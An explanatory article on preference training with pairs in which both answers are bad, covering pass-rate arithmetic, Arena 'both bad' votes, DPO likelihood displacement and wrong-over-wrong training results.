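# Preference Pairs With Two Bad Answers: Training on Prompts Beyond a Model's Ability

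## Why a model's two answers to a hard prompt are often both bad

Preference training is a way to improve a language model by comparing its answers. The model answers a request (the prompt) two or more times, a judge (a person or another language model) picks the better answer, and training then pushes the model to write more answers like the winner and fewer like the loser. Developers rely on comparisons because many requests have no answer key. For example, it is hard to write a program that checks whether a story is engaging, but a reader can usually say which of two stories is better.

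Training on preference pairs makes the most obvious sense when at least one of the two answers is worth imitating. When a prompt is beyond the model's ability, often neither answer is. The judge can then only pick the less bad one, which the training step still treats as the winner. Trainers can keep such a pair, add a good answer from a stronger model or a person, draw more samples in the hope of a good one, or leave the prompt out. To choose among these options, they need some idea of where such pairs come from and how common they are.

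### One round of training on one hard prompt

Suppose we ask a model that can do school mathematics how many ways dominoes can cover a 3-by-10 board. The right answer is 571. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they think of it as a source of answers with given probabilities.

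Suppose the policy's first answer cuts the 3-by-10 board into five 3-by-2 blocks, notes that dominoes can cover each block in three ways, and multiplies to get 3⁵ = 243. This misses the 328 coverings in which some domino lies across a cut. The second answer uses the formula for a board two squares wide and gets 89. These two answers form a *pair*. A judge who has to pick one will probably pick 243, since that answer at least concerns the right board. The judge's pick is the *label*, and it makes 243 the *chosen* answer and 89 the *rejected* one. "Chosen" means only that the judge picked that answer over the other, so a chosen answer can be wrong, as it is here.

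On a task like this, a trainer could also use a *verifier*, a procedure that marks a single answer right or wrong. For the domino problem, it compares the final number with 571; for a programming task, it runs a set of tests. Verifiers sometimes make mistakes (a test suite can miss a bug), but the domino verifier would fail both answers. The trainer would then know that neither is correct, which the preference label alone doesn't show.

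Many systems next train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from a large number of labelled pairs to give any answer a numerical score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's. The trainer then adjusts the policy so that it writes answers with high scores. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves. By either route, 243 enters training on the winning side.

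*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a DPO cycle in which the current policy generates several candidate answers to each prompt in a batch, a language model labels pairs of these answers, and the policy is updated. The updated policy then answers the next batch. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), a reward model scores all the candidates for a prompt, and the highest scorer becomes the chosen answer and the lowest the rejected one. The paper cites earlier work in which five candidates per prompt were enough for large gains, but the highest-scoring of five answers can still be bad.

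Training in repeated rounds like this is called *iterative* preference training, or *online* when the rounds are very short. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the report on an early family of open chat models, describes a slower version in which human annotators compared answers in weekly batches. Its explanation of why each round needs fresh answers still holds. As the policy improved, its answers changed, and a reward model trained on the old answers could quickly lose accuracy on the new ones. This mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the policy would now produce is called *distribution shift*. Answers are *on-policy* if they come from the current policy and *off-policy* if they come from another model, a person or a much earlier version. Staying on-policy avoids the mismatch, but then the better answer in a pair is only as good as the best one the policy happened to write.

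### What counts as both bad

A *both-bad pair* is two unacceptable answers to the same prompt. If exactly one answer is acceptable, the pair is *mixed*. On checkable tasks, the verifier decides whether an answer is acceptable. On other tasks, someone has to set a standard, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote theirs down in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their public dataset contains 40,476 comparisons, and they sought three to five independent annotators for each. Annotators chose one of six grades of preference, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or a seventh option, "Neither response is valid".

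Annotators could choose that seventh option only if they rated both answers 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. A 1 means the answer is useless, and a 2 means it mostly misses what the user wanted but is still usable in some small way. The guidelines reserve the option for egregious failures, where neither answer follows the instructions or gives a correct result. If both answers have room for improvement but neither has a critical error, annotators give an ordinary preference.

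The domino pair seems to qualify. But the same guidelines call for a plain "better" when one answer is misleading or follows only some of the instructions and the other is completely wrong. An annotator who gave 243 some credit for counting the blocks correctly could reasonably choose that grade, and the pair would then go into the data as a normal win. So the option probably covers fewer pairs than the definition above.

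Wang and colleagues discarded any comparison that received even one "neither" label, whatever the other annotators thought. Their 2024 dataset, which offered the same option, gives a rough idea of how often this happened. They report that under 10% of its comparisons had fewer than three useful annotations because annotators had either skipped the task or marked both answers invalid. This figure does not measure how often annotators chose "neither", since it also counts skips and leaves out comparisons that had five annotators and lost only one or two. We can say more confidently that a reward model trained on the released HelpSteer3 comparisons has not been trained on any pair that an annotator labeled "neither".

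The guidelines have another flag, "Task is beyond model capability", for requests that need something the models may lack altogether, such as internet access, the current date or the ability to draw a picture. Annotators did not rate these tasks. A very hard mathematics problem would not get this flag, because the model can attempt it, even if it fails.

Both-bad pairs are also easy to confuse with pairs that are merely close. Two good answers may differ only in formatting, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines reserve "slightly better" for such small differences, with the shorter answer as the default winner in a tie. Closeness concerns the gap between two answers, while badness concerns their level. Helpfulness ratings of 5 and 4 have the same gap as ratings of 2 and 1. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study of votes on pairs of answers, put the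 distinction into a formula. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r the lowest quality the voter will accept. Then

- the pair is both bad if max(q_a, q_b) < r;
- answer A is better if q_a > q_b.

The threshold r appears only in the condition for "both bad". A judge who must name a winner reports only which answer is better, so the trainer never learns whether the winner was above or below r. Wang and colleagues forced the choice in all but the worst cases to stop annotators from avoiding a decision and to make them look harder at small differences.

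### How often two samples both fail

Write p for the *pass rate*, the probability that one sample from the policy on a given prompt is acceptable. The probability that a sample is bad is then 1 − p. Two samples drawn separately from the same policy are independent once the prompt is fixed, because the random choices in one have no influence on those in the other. The probabilities multiply:

- both bad: (1 − p)²
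- mixed: 2p(1 − p)
- both good: p²

With p = 0.1, that gives 0.9² = 81% both bad, 18% mixed and 1% both good.

| Pass rate p | Both bad | Mixed | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |

Even at a pass rate of 0.3, about half the pairs contain no acceptable answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that fits the table: training on two samples per prompt works best at pass rates between 30% and 70%, and below 10% it often produces two failures and no signal. The guide is discussing a related method in which a verifier marks each answer, so two wrong answers get the same mark and provide no contrast to train on. In preference training, the judge still picks a winner when both answers are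 wrong, so the failure goes unnoticed.

A trainer who knows only the average pass rate of a prompt set will usually underestimate the number of both-bad pairs. If every prompt has p = 0.5, 25% of pairs are both bad. If half the prompts are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1), the average is still 0.5, but 41% of pairs are both bad (half of 1% plus half of 81%), and the share of mixed pairs falls from 50% to 18%.

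Averaged over prompts, the both-bad share equals (1 − m)² + v, where m is the mean pass rate and v is the variance of the pass rate across prompts. In the uneven set, every prompt's pass rate is 0.4 away from the mean, so v = 0.16 and the share is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The share is therefore never lower than the naive figure (1 − m)², and equals it only if all prompts are equally hard. It is at most 1 − m, which it reaches when the policy always succeeds on some prompts and always fails on the rest.

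Prompts in a real dataset can differ widely in how likely a model is to answer them well. For the safety data described in *Llama 2*, Meta asked annotators to write adversarial prompts, pick the better of two answers and record whether each answer was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. Overall, 56% of the answers were safe (47 plus half of 18). If every prompt had the same 56% chance of getting a safe answer, both answers would have been unsafe in only 19% of comparisons, and exactly one would have been safe in 49%.

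This comparison is imperfect because the answers in each pair came from two variants of the model, and because Meta left out comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. That exclusion makes the share of mixed pairs look smaller than it was. But for it to account for the whole difference, annotators would have had to prefer the unsafe answer more than three times as often as the safe one. Uneven difficulty is the more likely explanation. The figures are old and are weak evidence about the safety of current models, but they come from a real pipeline, and in 82% of its safety comparisons the label ranked two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

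Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, study training in which a model answers each prompt G times and a verifier marks every answer. If each answer has probability p of being correct, the chance that all G get the same mark is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 2, the second term is the chance that both answers are bad. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that all the answers would get the same mark in 44% of groups of eight. If every problem had a 50% solve rate, the figure would be below 1%. Many of the problems must therefore be very easy or very hard, but the 44% includes both all-right and all-wrong groups, so it doesn't show how many are very hard.

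All of this depends on a pass rate, which requires a verifier or at least an agreed threshold for a passing answer. Where neither exists, *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* uses the mean reward of several samples as a proxy for the prompt's difficulty.

### Two samples, one gap in knowledge

If the first answer to a prompt drawn at random from the uneven set is bad, the chance that the second is bad too is 0.41 / 0.5, or 82%, even though the policy answers well half the time overall. The first answer doesn't affect the second, but a bad first answer is evidence that the prompt is one of the hard ones.

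A model's two answers to a hard prompt are often both bad because they come from the same trained network, with the same knowledge and misconceptions. Sampling again changes the wording, sometimes the approach, and often whether a careless slip occurs, but it does not supply a missing fact or method. If the model knows the right method for the domino problem and sometimes gets the arithmetic wrong, a second try may well succeed. But a model that has never learned to count coverings that cross a cut will most likely fail again, perhaps in a different way.

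A model's two bad answers may contain different mistakes, but sometimes they contain the same one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions. When a model's most probable answer was wrong, they randomly sampled 15 more, and they called the mistake a self-consistent error if all 15 meant the same thing as the first answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors are the most awkward cases for preference training, because both answers in the pair contain the same mistake and the judge can compare only their phrasing and presentation. The experiment used short factual questions and a fairly low degree of randomness, which favours repetition, so it does not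 show how often longer answers share the same errors.

Different models tend to have different weaknesses. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The larger model could still have been wrong in some other way on the rest, but the result suggests that pairs drawn from two models behave differently from on-policy pairs. If the models have pass rates p_a and p_b on a prompt, both answers fail with probability (1 − p_a)(1 − p_b). When a policy with a 0.1 pass rate is paired with a model with a 0.6 pass rate, both answers are bad 36% of the time, compared with 81% when both come from the policy.

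Training lowers the both-bad rate on a fixed set of prompts. If the pass rate on a prompt climbs from 0.1 to 0.6, its both-bad rate drops from 81% to 16%. But prompts the policy has mastered yield pairs of two good answers, which leave little to correct, so trainers have good reason to replace them with harder ones. People who build preference datasets do this deliberately. Wang and colleagues argue that because people now use models for harder work, these datasets need a range of challenging tasks for training to stay effective. If the new prompts have a pass rate of 0.1, the both-bad rate returns to 81%, even though the policy is considerably better than it was at the start.

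### Rates on a public website

The largest collection of judgments on pairs of answers comes from Arena, a website formerly named Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for model A, model B, a tie or both bad, as LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains. Peter Gostev of Arena analysed the "both bad" votes in a talk that appears in AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). He kept only contests between the top 25 models, so that weak models would not dominate the count. Visitors rejected both answers in roughly 17–20% of votes before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The share fell to about 12% after o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and to about 9% in the most recent period.

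The rate varies a lot by task. Gostev put it at around 25–27% for mathematics early on. It has since fallen steeply there, but less for creative writing. For software requests from people with expert needs, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

The both-bad rate in on-policy training on hard prompts is probably higher than Arena's 9%, though it is unclear by how much. Arena's pairs come from two different models, which are less likely to share a gap than two samples from one policy. Arena's visitors also ask about whatever they need, whereas a trainer may pick prompts because the policy struggles with them. The prompts on Arena have changed over the years as well. Gostev thinks people now ask much harder questions, in which case the fall from 20% to 9% understates how much the models have improved. LMArena classed 37% of recent prompts as hard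 and reported a substantial increase, but it had also switched to a classifier that recognises more of the hard prompts, which may account for part of the increase.

Judges also became more likely to reject both answers from the same two models. Chen and colleagues examined nearly 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 17.0% were "both bad" and 18.7% were ties. When they compared votes on the same pair of unchanged models over time, the "both bad" share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The rise persisted when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and individual visitors also voted "both bad" more often over time. They attribute the rise to higher standards, although they cannot tell from their data whether visitors demanded better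 answers or examined each answer more closely.

Over the same sixteen months, the models on the site improved so much that an average model from the end would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet the overall "both bad" share was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Verdicts on which answer was better were much steadier. When the same two models were compared throughout 2024, the stronger one's share of decided votes stayed the same. Pooling "both bad" labels from different months therefore mixes different standards, even where the labels for the better answer still agree.

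## What preference training does with two bad answers

When a judge picks 243 over 89, the trainer learns that 243 is the better answer to the domino problem. What training does with this depends on the formula that connects labels to scores. Most preference training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

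P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function. Adding a constant c to both scores multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and the factor cancels. Scores of 2 and 1 therefore predict that A wins 73% of the time, and so do scores of −2 and −3. Even if positive scores stood for good answers and negative scores for bad ones, no number of comparisons between A and B could reveal which case was the real one. The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so the level of the scores drops out of it too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, accordingly warns against reading a reward model's raw score as a measure of absolute quality.

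The missing level would matter less if the trainer knew how all the possible answers compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves that two scoring functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. So a trainer who knew that 571 scores five points above 243 could train a good policy without knowing whether either score was high. But a both-bad pair gives only the gap between two wrong answers, and training a good policy requires the gap between the wrong answers and the right one.

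Judges can supply the level if they have a way to reject everything. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add "neither" as a third option and fix its score at 0, which gives

P(neither) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The predicted chance of a "neither" vote is now 9% for answers scoring 2 and 1, and 84% for answers scoring −2 and −3. Wang and colleagues discarded comparisons with "neither" votes, but a reward model can learn from them.

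### The DPO update

In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses the distance the policy has moved from a *reference policy*, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to the prompt, and π_ref(y) for the reference's probability. The implied score is

s(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β controls how closely training holds the policy to the reference. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B:

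loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] ).

Each training step moves the network's weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss, which is

β · σ(s(B) − s(A)) · [∇ log π(A) − ∇ log π(B)].

∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The bracket therefore makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front sets the size of the step. This factor is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly relative to the reference, and it shrinks as the ranking comes to match the label.

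At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both implied scores are 0 and the factor is β/2 for every pair. A pair of wrong answers therefore starts with the same weight as a pair with one right answer and one wrong one. The factor never reaches zero, because σ is positive for any finite input. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, add that mislabelled and ambiguous pairs can get especially strong updates, since the policy tends to keep ranking them wrongly. If judges find two wrong answers harder to rank than a right and a wrong one, pairs of wrong answers will be overrepresented among the mislabelled and ambiguous pairs.

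The quality of the two answers in a pair seems to matter in practice, even though the formula omits it. *AIR* (2025) compared DPO runs on pairs with similar gaps in score. Runs whose chosen answers scored 8 or more did 9.35 points better overall than runs whose chosen answers scored 6 or less. But the low-scoring pairs may also have come from harder prompts, so the quality of the answers might not explain the whole difference.

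### A prompt with three possible answers

A small example shows how a DPO step affects an answer outside the pair. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the policy gives the correct one with probability 0.02, wrong answer A with probability 0.58 and wrong answer B with probability 0.40. The policy stores a number called a *logit* for each answer. An answer's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all three exponentials.

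Raising log π(A) pushes A's logit up and pushes every logit down in proportion to that answer's probability. Lowering log π(B) pushes B's logit down and every logit up by the same proportions, so the proportional parts cancel. A DPO step on "A over B" therefore raises A's logit by some amount d, lowers B's by d and leaves the correct answer's logit where it was. With d = 1, the exponentials become

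- correct: 0.02
- wrong A: 0.58 × 2.718 = 1.577
- wrong B: 0.40 / 2.718 = 0.147

The three exponentials add up to 1.744, and dividing each by this total gives 1.1% for the correct answer, 90.4% for A and 8.4% for B. The correct answer lost almost half its probability because A's exponential grew by more than B's shrank. A trainer who samples until a correct answer appears would now need 87 tries on average, up from 50.

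| Training step (d = 1) | Correct | Wrong A | Wrong B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| A over B | 1.1% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| B over A | 1.5% | 16.2% | 82.3% |
| Correct over A | 8.1% | 32.0% | 59.9% |

The correct answer loses probability here whichever wrong answer the judge prefers. Training on a pair with one correct and one wrong answer would quadruple the correct answer's probability, but two samples from this policy include the correct answer only 4% of the time. They consist of one A and one B 46% of the time.

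The correct answer can also gain from a both-bad pair. Write a, b and c for the starting probabilities of the chosen, rejected and correct answers. The correct answer's exponential stays the same, so its probability rises exactly when the new total is smaller than the old one:

a·e^d + b·e^(−d) + c < a + b + c

a(e^d − 1) < b(1 − e^(−d))

b/a > e^d

The last line follows because 1 − e^(−d) equals (e^d − 1)/e^d. So the rejected answer must be more than e^d times as probable as the chosen one. For a tiny step, it only has to be more probable, but at d = 1 it must be more than about 2.7 times as probable.

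Suppose the policy gives the rejected answer 88% of the time, the chosen one 10% and the correct one 2%. The ratio of rejected to chosen is 8.8, and a step with d = 1 raises the correct answer's probability from 2% to 3.2%. Most of the probability that the rejected answer loses still goes to the chosen answer, which is also wrong and rises from 10% to 44%.

The gain also doesn't last if training continues on the same pair. In this example, the probability of the correct answer peaks at 3.3% when d is about 1.1, returns to 2% when d is about 2.2, and falls to 1% by d = 3, because the chosen wrong answer has become the most likely one. The shrinking factor in the DPO update slows this only a little. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor drops only from 0.50β to 0.35β by d = 3.

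### Weights that many answers share

A real network computes the probabilities of all answers to all prompts from the same weights, not from a separate logit for each complete answer. A training step on one pair therefore also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody sampled, so the policy may learn something general from a pair of bad answers.

In the domino problem, the solution that gives 243 and the correct one, which gives 571, both concern a board three squares wide. If the update strengthens whatever part of the network tracks the board's width, 571 may become more likely along with 243. In the three-answer example with A at 58%, if A's logit rose by 1, the correct answer would become more likely only if its own logit rose by more than log 1.744, or 0.56, a little over half as much. But if the judge preferred 243 for its tidy layout, the policy might just learn to lay out wrong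 answers more tidily.

Some of what DPO teaches beyond its training prompts may come from making rejected answers less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the upward push on chosen answers and the downward push on rejected ones separately. On material like the training data, the downward push had no clear effect in moving the policy towards its final state. On unfamiliar material, it had an effect later in training. This finding concerns preference pairs in general, though experiments on pairs of wrong answers have also found gains.

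### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In real networks, the chosen answer often becomes less likely even while the loss falls, whereas in the three-answer example it always becomes more likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so training can reduce it by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, even if the chosen answer's probability also falls. For example, probabilities of 90% and 9% give the same loss as 1% and 0.1%, but in the second case almost 99% of the policy's answers are neither the chosen nor the rejected one.

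Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss goes down, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Others had already noticed this effect but attributed it to complications such as long answers or large datasets. Razin and colleagues produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of answering "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

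Here is a simplified version of their explanation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers and computes the word's logit by multiplying that list with the network's internal state. Suppose each list held only one number, measuring how negative the word is: −2 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 3 for "Never". The only difference between "No" and "Never" would be that "No" is less negative, so the DPO step would shift the internal state in the less negative direction. A shift of one unit changes the logits by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the label requires, but only the logit for "Yes" has risen.

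For longer answers, their theory predicts that displacement is worse when the chosen and rejected answers put the network into similar internal states. They turned this into a similarity score,

CHES = ⟨H(A), H(B)⟩ − ‖H(A)‖²,

where H adds up the network's internal states over the course of an answer, and the angle brackets multiply two such sums entry by entry and add the results. They then ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The higher the CHES score of a set, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in the low-scoring sets the chosen answers gained. The amount of text that differed between the two answers was a poor predictor.

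Preference training can make both answers in a pair less likely, which might seem welcome when both are wrong. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) provides some theory for when this happens, proving that the DPO loss fits two objectives equally well. One penalises the policy for drifting from the reference on any possible answer, and the other only on answers in the data. Under the second objective, if some answer outside the pair scores at least as high as both answers in it, the best policy gives each of the two at most 1/e (37%) of its reference probability. A pair of bad answers meets that condition as long as a good answer exists and the scores reflect its quality.

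In the first three-answer example, this would leave A and B with at most 36% between them and the correct answer with the rest. But a real prompt has many other wrong answers, and the pair contains no information about which unsampled answer is right.

Razin and colleagues' safety experiment gives some idea of where the probability can go. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two answers to each request from the model they were about to train. They preferred refusals to compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO was meant to increase refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

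Razin and colleagues then trained separately on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two compliant answers. The compliant pairs are the both-bad pairs in this setting. Refusal rates fell in both cases, even though the chosen compliant answers lost probability. Pairs with two answers of the same type tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusal rates.

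This suggests that similarity causes the harm, since pairs of good answers caused it too. Pairs of bad answers are most at risk when both make the same mistake in different words, as in the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found. The result comes from small models and a task in which answers fall into two opposite types, so it may overstate the harm elsewhere. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where displacement may be harmless. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), however, cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to degrade mathematical reasoning, and links them to how few answers to such problems are correct.

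Displacement can also occur when the rejected answer was already very unlikely. In the three-answer example, the proportional parts of the two pushes cancelled. Real answers are sequences of words or word pieces. Once two answers diverge, the pushes act on the policy's predictions at different points in the text and no longer cancel. Suppose the policy gives three next words probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at one point, and training pushes down the third. A step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second word loses about half its probability, although it appeared in neither answer.

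Researchers call this the *squeezing effect* because it moves probability into whatever the policy already favoured. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured it on Pythia-410M, another small open model. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the policy's own top choices rose by 5.85. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by 14.45, so the run looked successful judged by its loss. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push on rejected answers that were already unlikely, the gap grew by only 8.5 to 8.9, but the log-probability of chosen answers rose by about 1.2.

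On hard prompts, the answer the policy already favours is usually wrong, so squeezing would make the policy more confident in a mistake. Iterative training is less prone to this than training on a fixed dataset. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy samples tend to come from regions where the policy is fairly confident, which weakens the effect. However, Razin and colleagues' pairs were also on-policy, and refusals still fell.

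### When every sample fails a pass/fail test

Reinforcement learning with a verifier treats the same two bad answers very differently. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the policy answers a prompt G times and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The trainer then computes an *advantage* for each answer,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant),

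and makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0 as well. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the rewards then contribute nothing to the update for that prompt. The policy's behaviour on it can still change through training on other prompts.

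Bay and Yearick show that the group's standard deviation sets the size of the update. If k of the G answers pass, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the answers pass and zero when all or none do. *DAPO* (2025), the report on an open-source training system, describes discarding groups where it is zero and sampling more prompts until the batch is full.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a sum over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in the group. A group of eight with one correct answer contains seven such pairs, and a group with no correct answers contains none. GRPO therefore never favours one wrong answer over another. *It Takes Two* (Wu, 2025) connects GRPO with groups of two directly to DPO and reports that it performs on par with groups of sixteen. When one of the two answers is correct, it gets an advantage of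 +1 and the wrong one gets −1, much like a DPO step.

GRPO and DPO behave differently when both samples fail, which happens 96% of the time at the 2% pass rate of the three-answer example. GRPO makes no update, which Cai and colleagues regard as a serious limitation because a model most needs to learn from the problems it cannot yet solve. DPO does update the model on a pair of bad answers, but the update may make the correct answer less likely.

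GRPO skips these prompts because the answers are marked pass or fail, and it would not skip them if a reward model scored the answers. Two wrong answers with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so their advantages are +1 and −1 (ignoring the small constant), the same as for one right answer and one wrong one. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny difference between two wrong answers produces a full-sized update.

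## Keeping the pair: the case that the less bad answer still teaches

The simplest response to a both-bad pair is to train on it anyway. People who defend this argue that preference training works on the difference between two answers, so even if both are bad, the pair is useful whenever the chosen answer is reliably better than the rejected one in a way that matters. In the domino problem, the useful difference is that 243 at least concerns the right board.

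The defence works only if the policy can end up better than the chosen answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a set of answers, can at best make 243 more frequent. Preference training might do better because its updates follow the difference between the two answers, so the policy could improve beyond the better one. That would make it most useful on hard prompts, where wrong answers are much easier to find than right ones.

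### Training on nothing but wrong answers

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested this directly with what they call *wrong-over-wrong* pairs, in which a less wrong answer beats a more wrong one. They chose four tasks on which they could measure how wrong an answer was:

- In Knowledge Crosswords, a model fills three blanks with names that fit a set of facts. The measure is the share of blanks it gets right.
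- In the shortest-path task, a model looks for the shortest route through a network. The measure is how close its route comes to the shortest one.
- In the biography task, the measure is the share of individual facts that passages from Wikipedia support.
- On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the measure is another model's rating of how plausible the selected option is.

For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers from each of three models (Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), removed the correct ones and paired up the rest. Most of their labels came from language-model judges, because a trainer working with a truly hard prompt has no correct answer to compare against. The researchers then used the measures to check how often the judges were right.

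The labelling methods were only a little better than chance, with an average accuracy of 55.3% compared with 50% for guessing. When GPT-4o compared two wrong answers directly, it picked the less wrong one 56.2% of the time. This rose to 62.4% when Yao and colleagues dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The best method reached 70.9%. In it, GPT-4o graded every answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest differences in grade.

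Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on sets of 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs. Its accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across eight versions of the training data and all four tasks, although none of the pairs contained a correct answer. Its remaining wrong answers were also closer to the correct ones.

Pairs with a right answer did better overall. The best run on right-over-wrong pairs gained an average of 13.4 points over three of the tasks, while the best wrong-over-wrong run gained about 6 points on the same three. But results differed greatly between tasks. The table gives accuracy for runs that used only Llama 3 8B's own answers, with the wrong-over-wrong pairs filtered for the widest gaps.

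| Task | Before training | Wrong over wrong | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 58.4% | 80.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 29.2% | 15.3% |

The shortest-path task is the only one of the three that the model usually failed, and on that task it learned more from pairs of wrong answers than from right-over-wrong pairs. One possible reason is that a slightly long route shares many steps with the shortest one, so a less wrong answer is nearly right. Another is that right-over-wrong pairs can come only from questions the model sometimes solves, which leaves out the hardest ones. This is good evidence for keeping both-bad pairs on some hard tasks, but it rests on about 62 test questions. When the pairs came from all three models, the results of the two kinds of training were closer, at 30.3% and 26.8%.

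It is less clear whether the labels themselves produced the gains. Yao and colleagues found no significant relation between label accuracy and the improvement in the model's accuracy. Labels taken from the measures, and therefore perfect by that standard, produced a gain of about 4 points with Llama's own answers, while the filtered GPT-4o labels produced a gain of 6. Perhaps a wide gap between the answers matters more than a correct label on every pair. The gains in accuracy also did not carry over to two related tasks that were not in the training data. On those tasks, the model's wrong answers became less wrong by 11.8 points on average, but its accuracy rose by only 0.2.

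### Learning from the gap between two weak models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose more generally that a pair can improve a model even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, and even if imitating that answer would make the model worse. "Delta" is their word for the gap in quality between the two answers.

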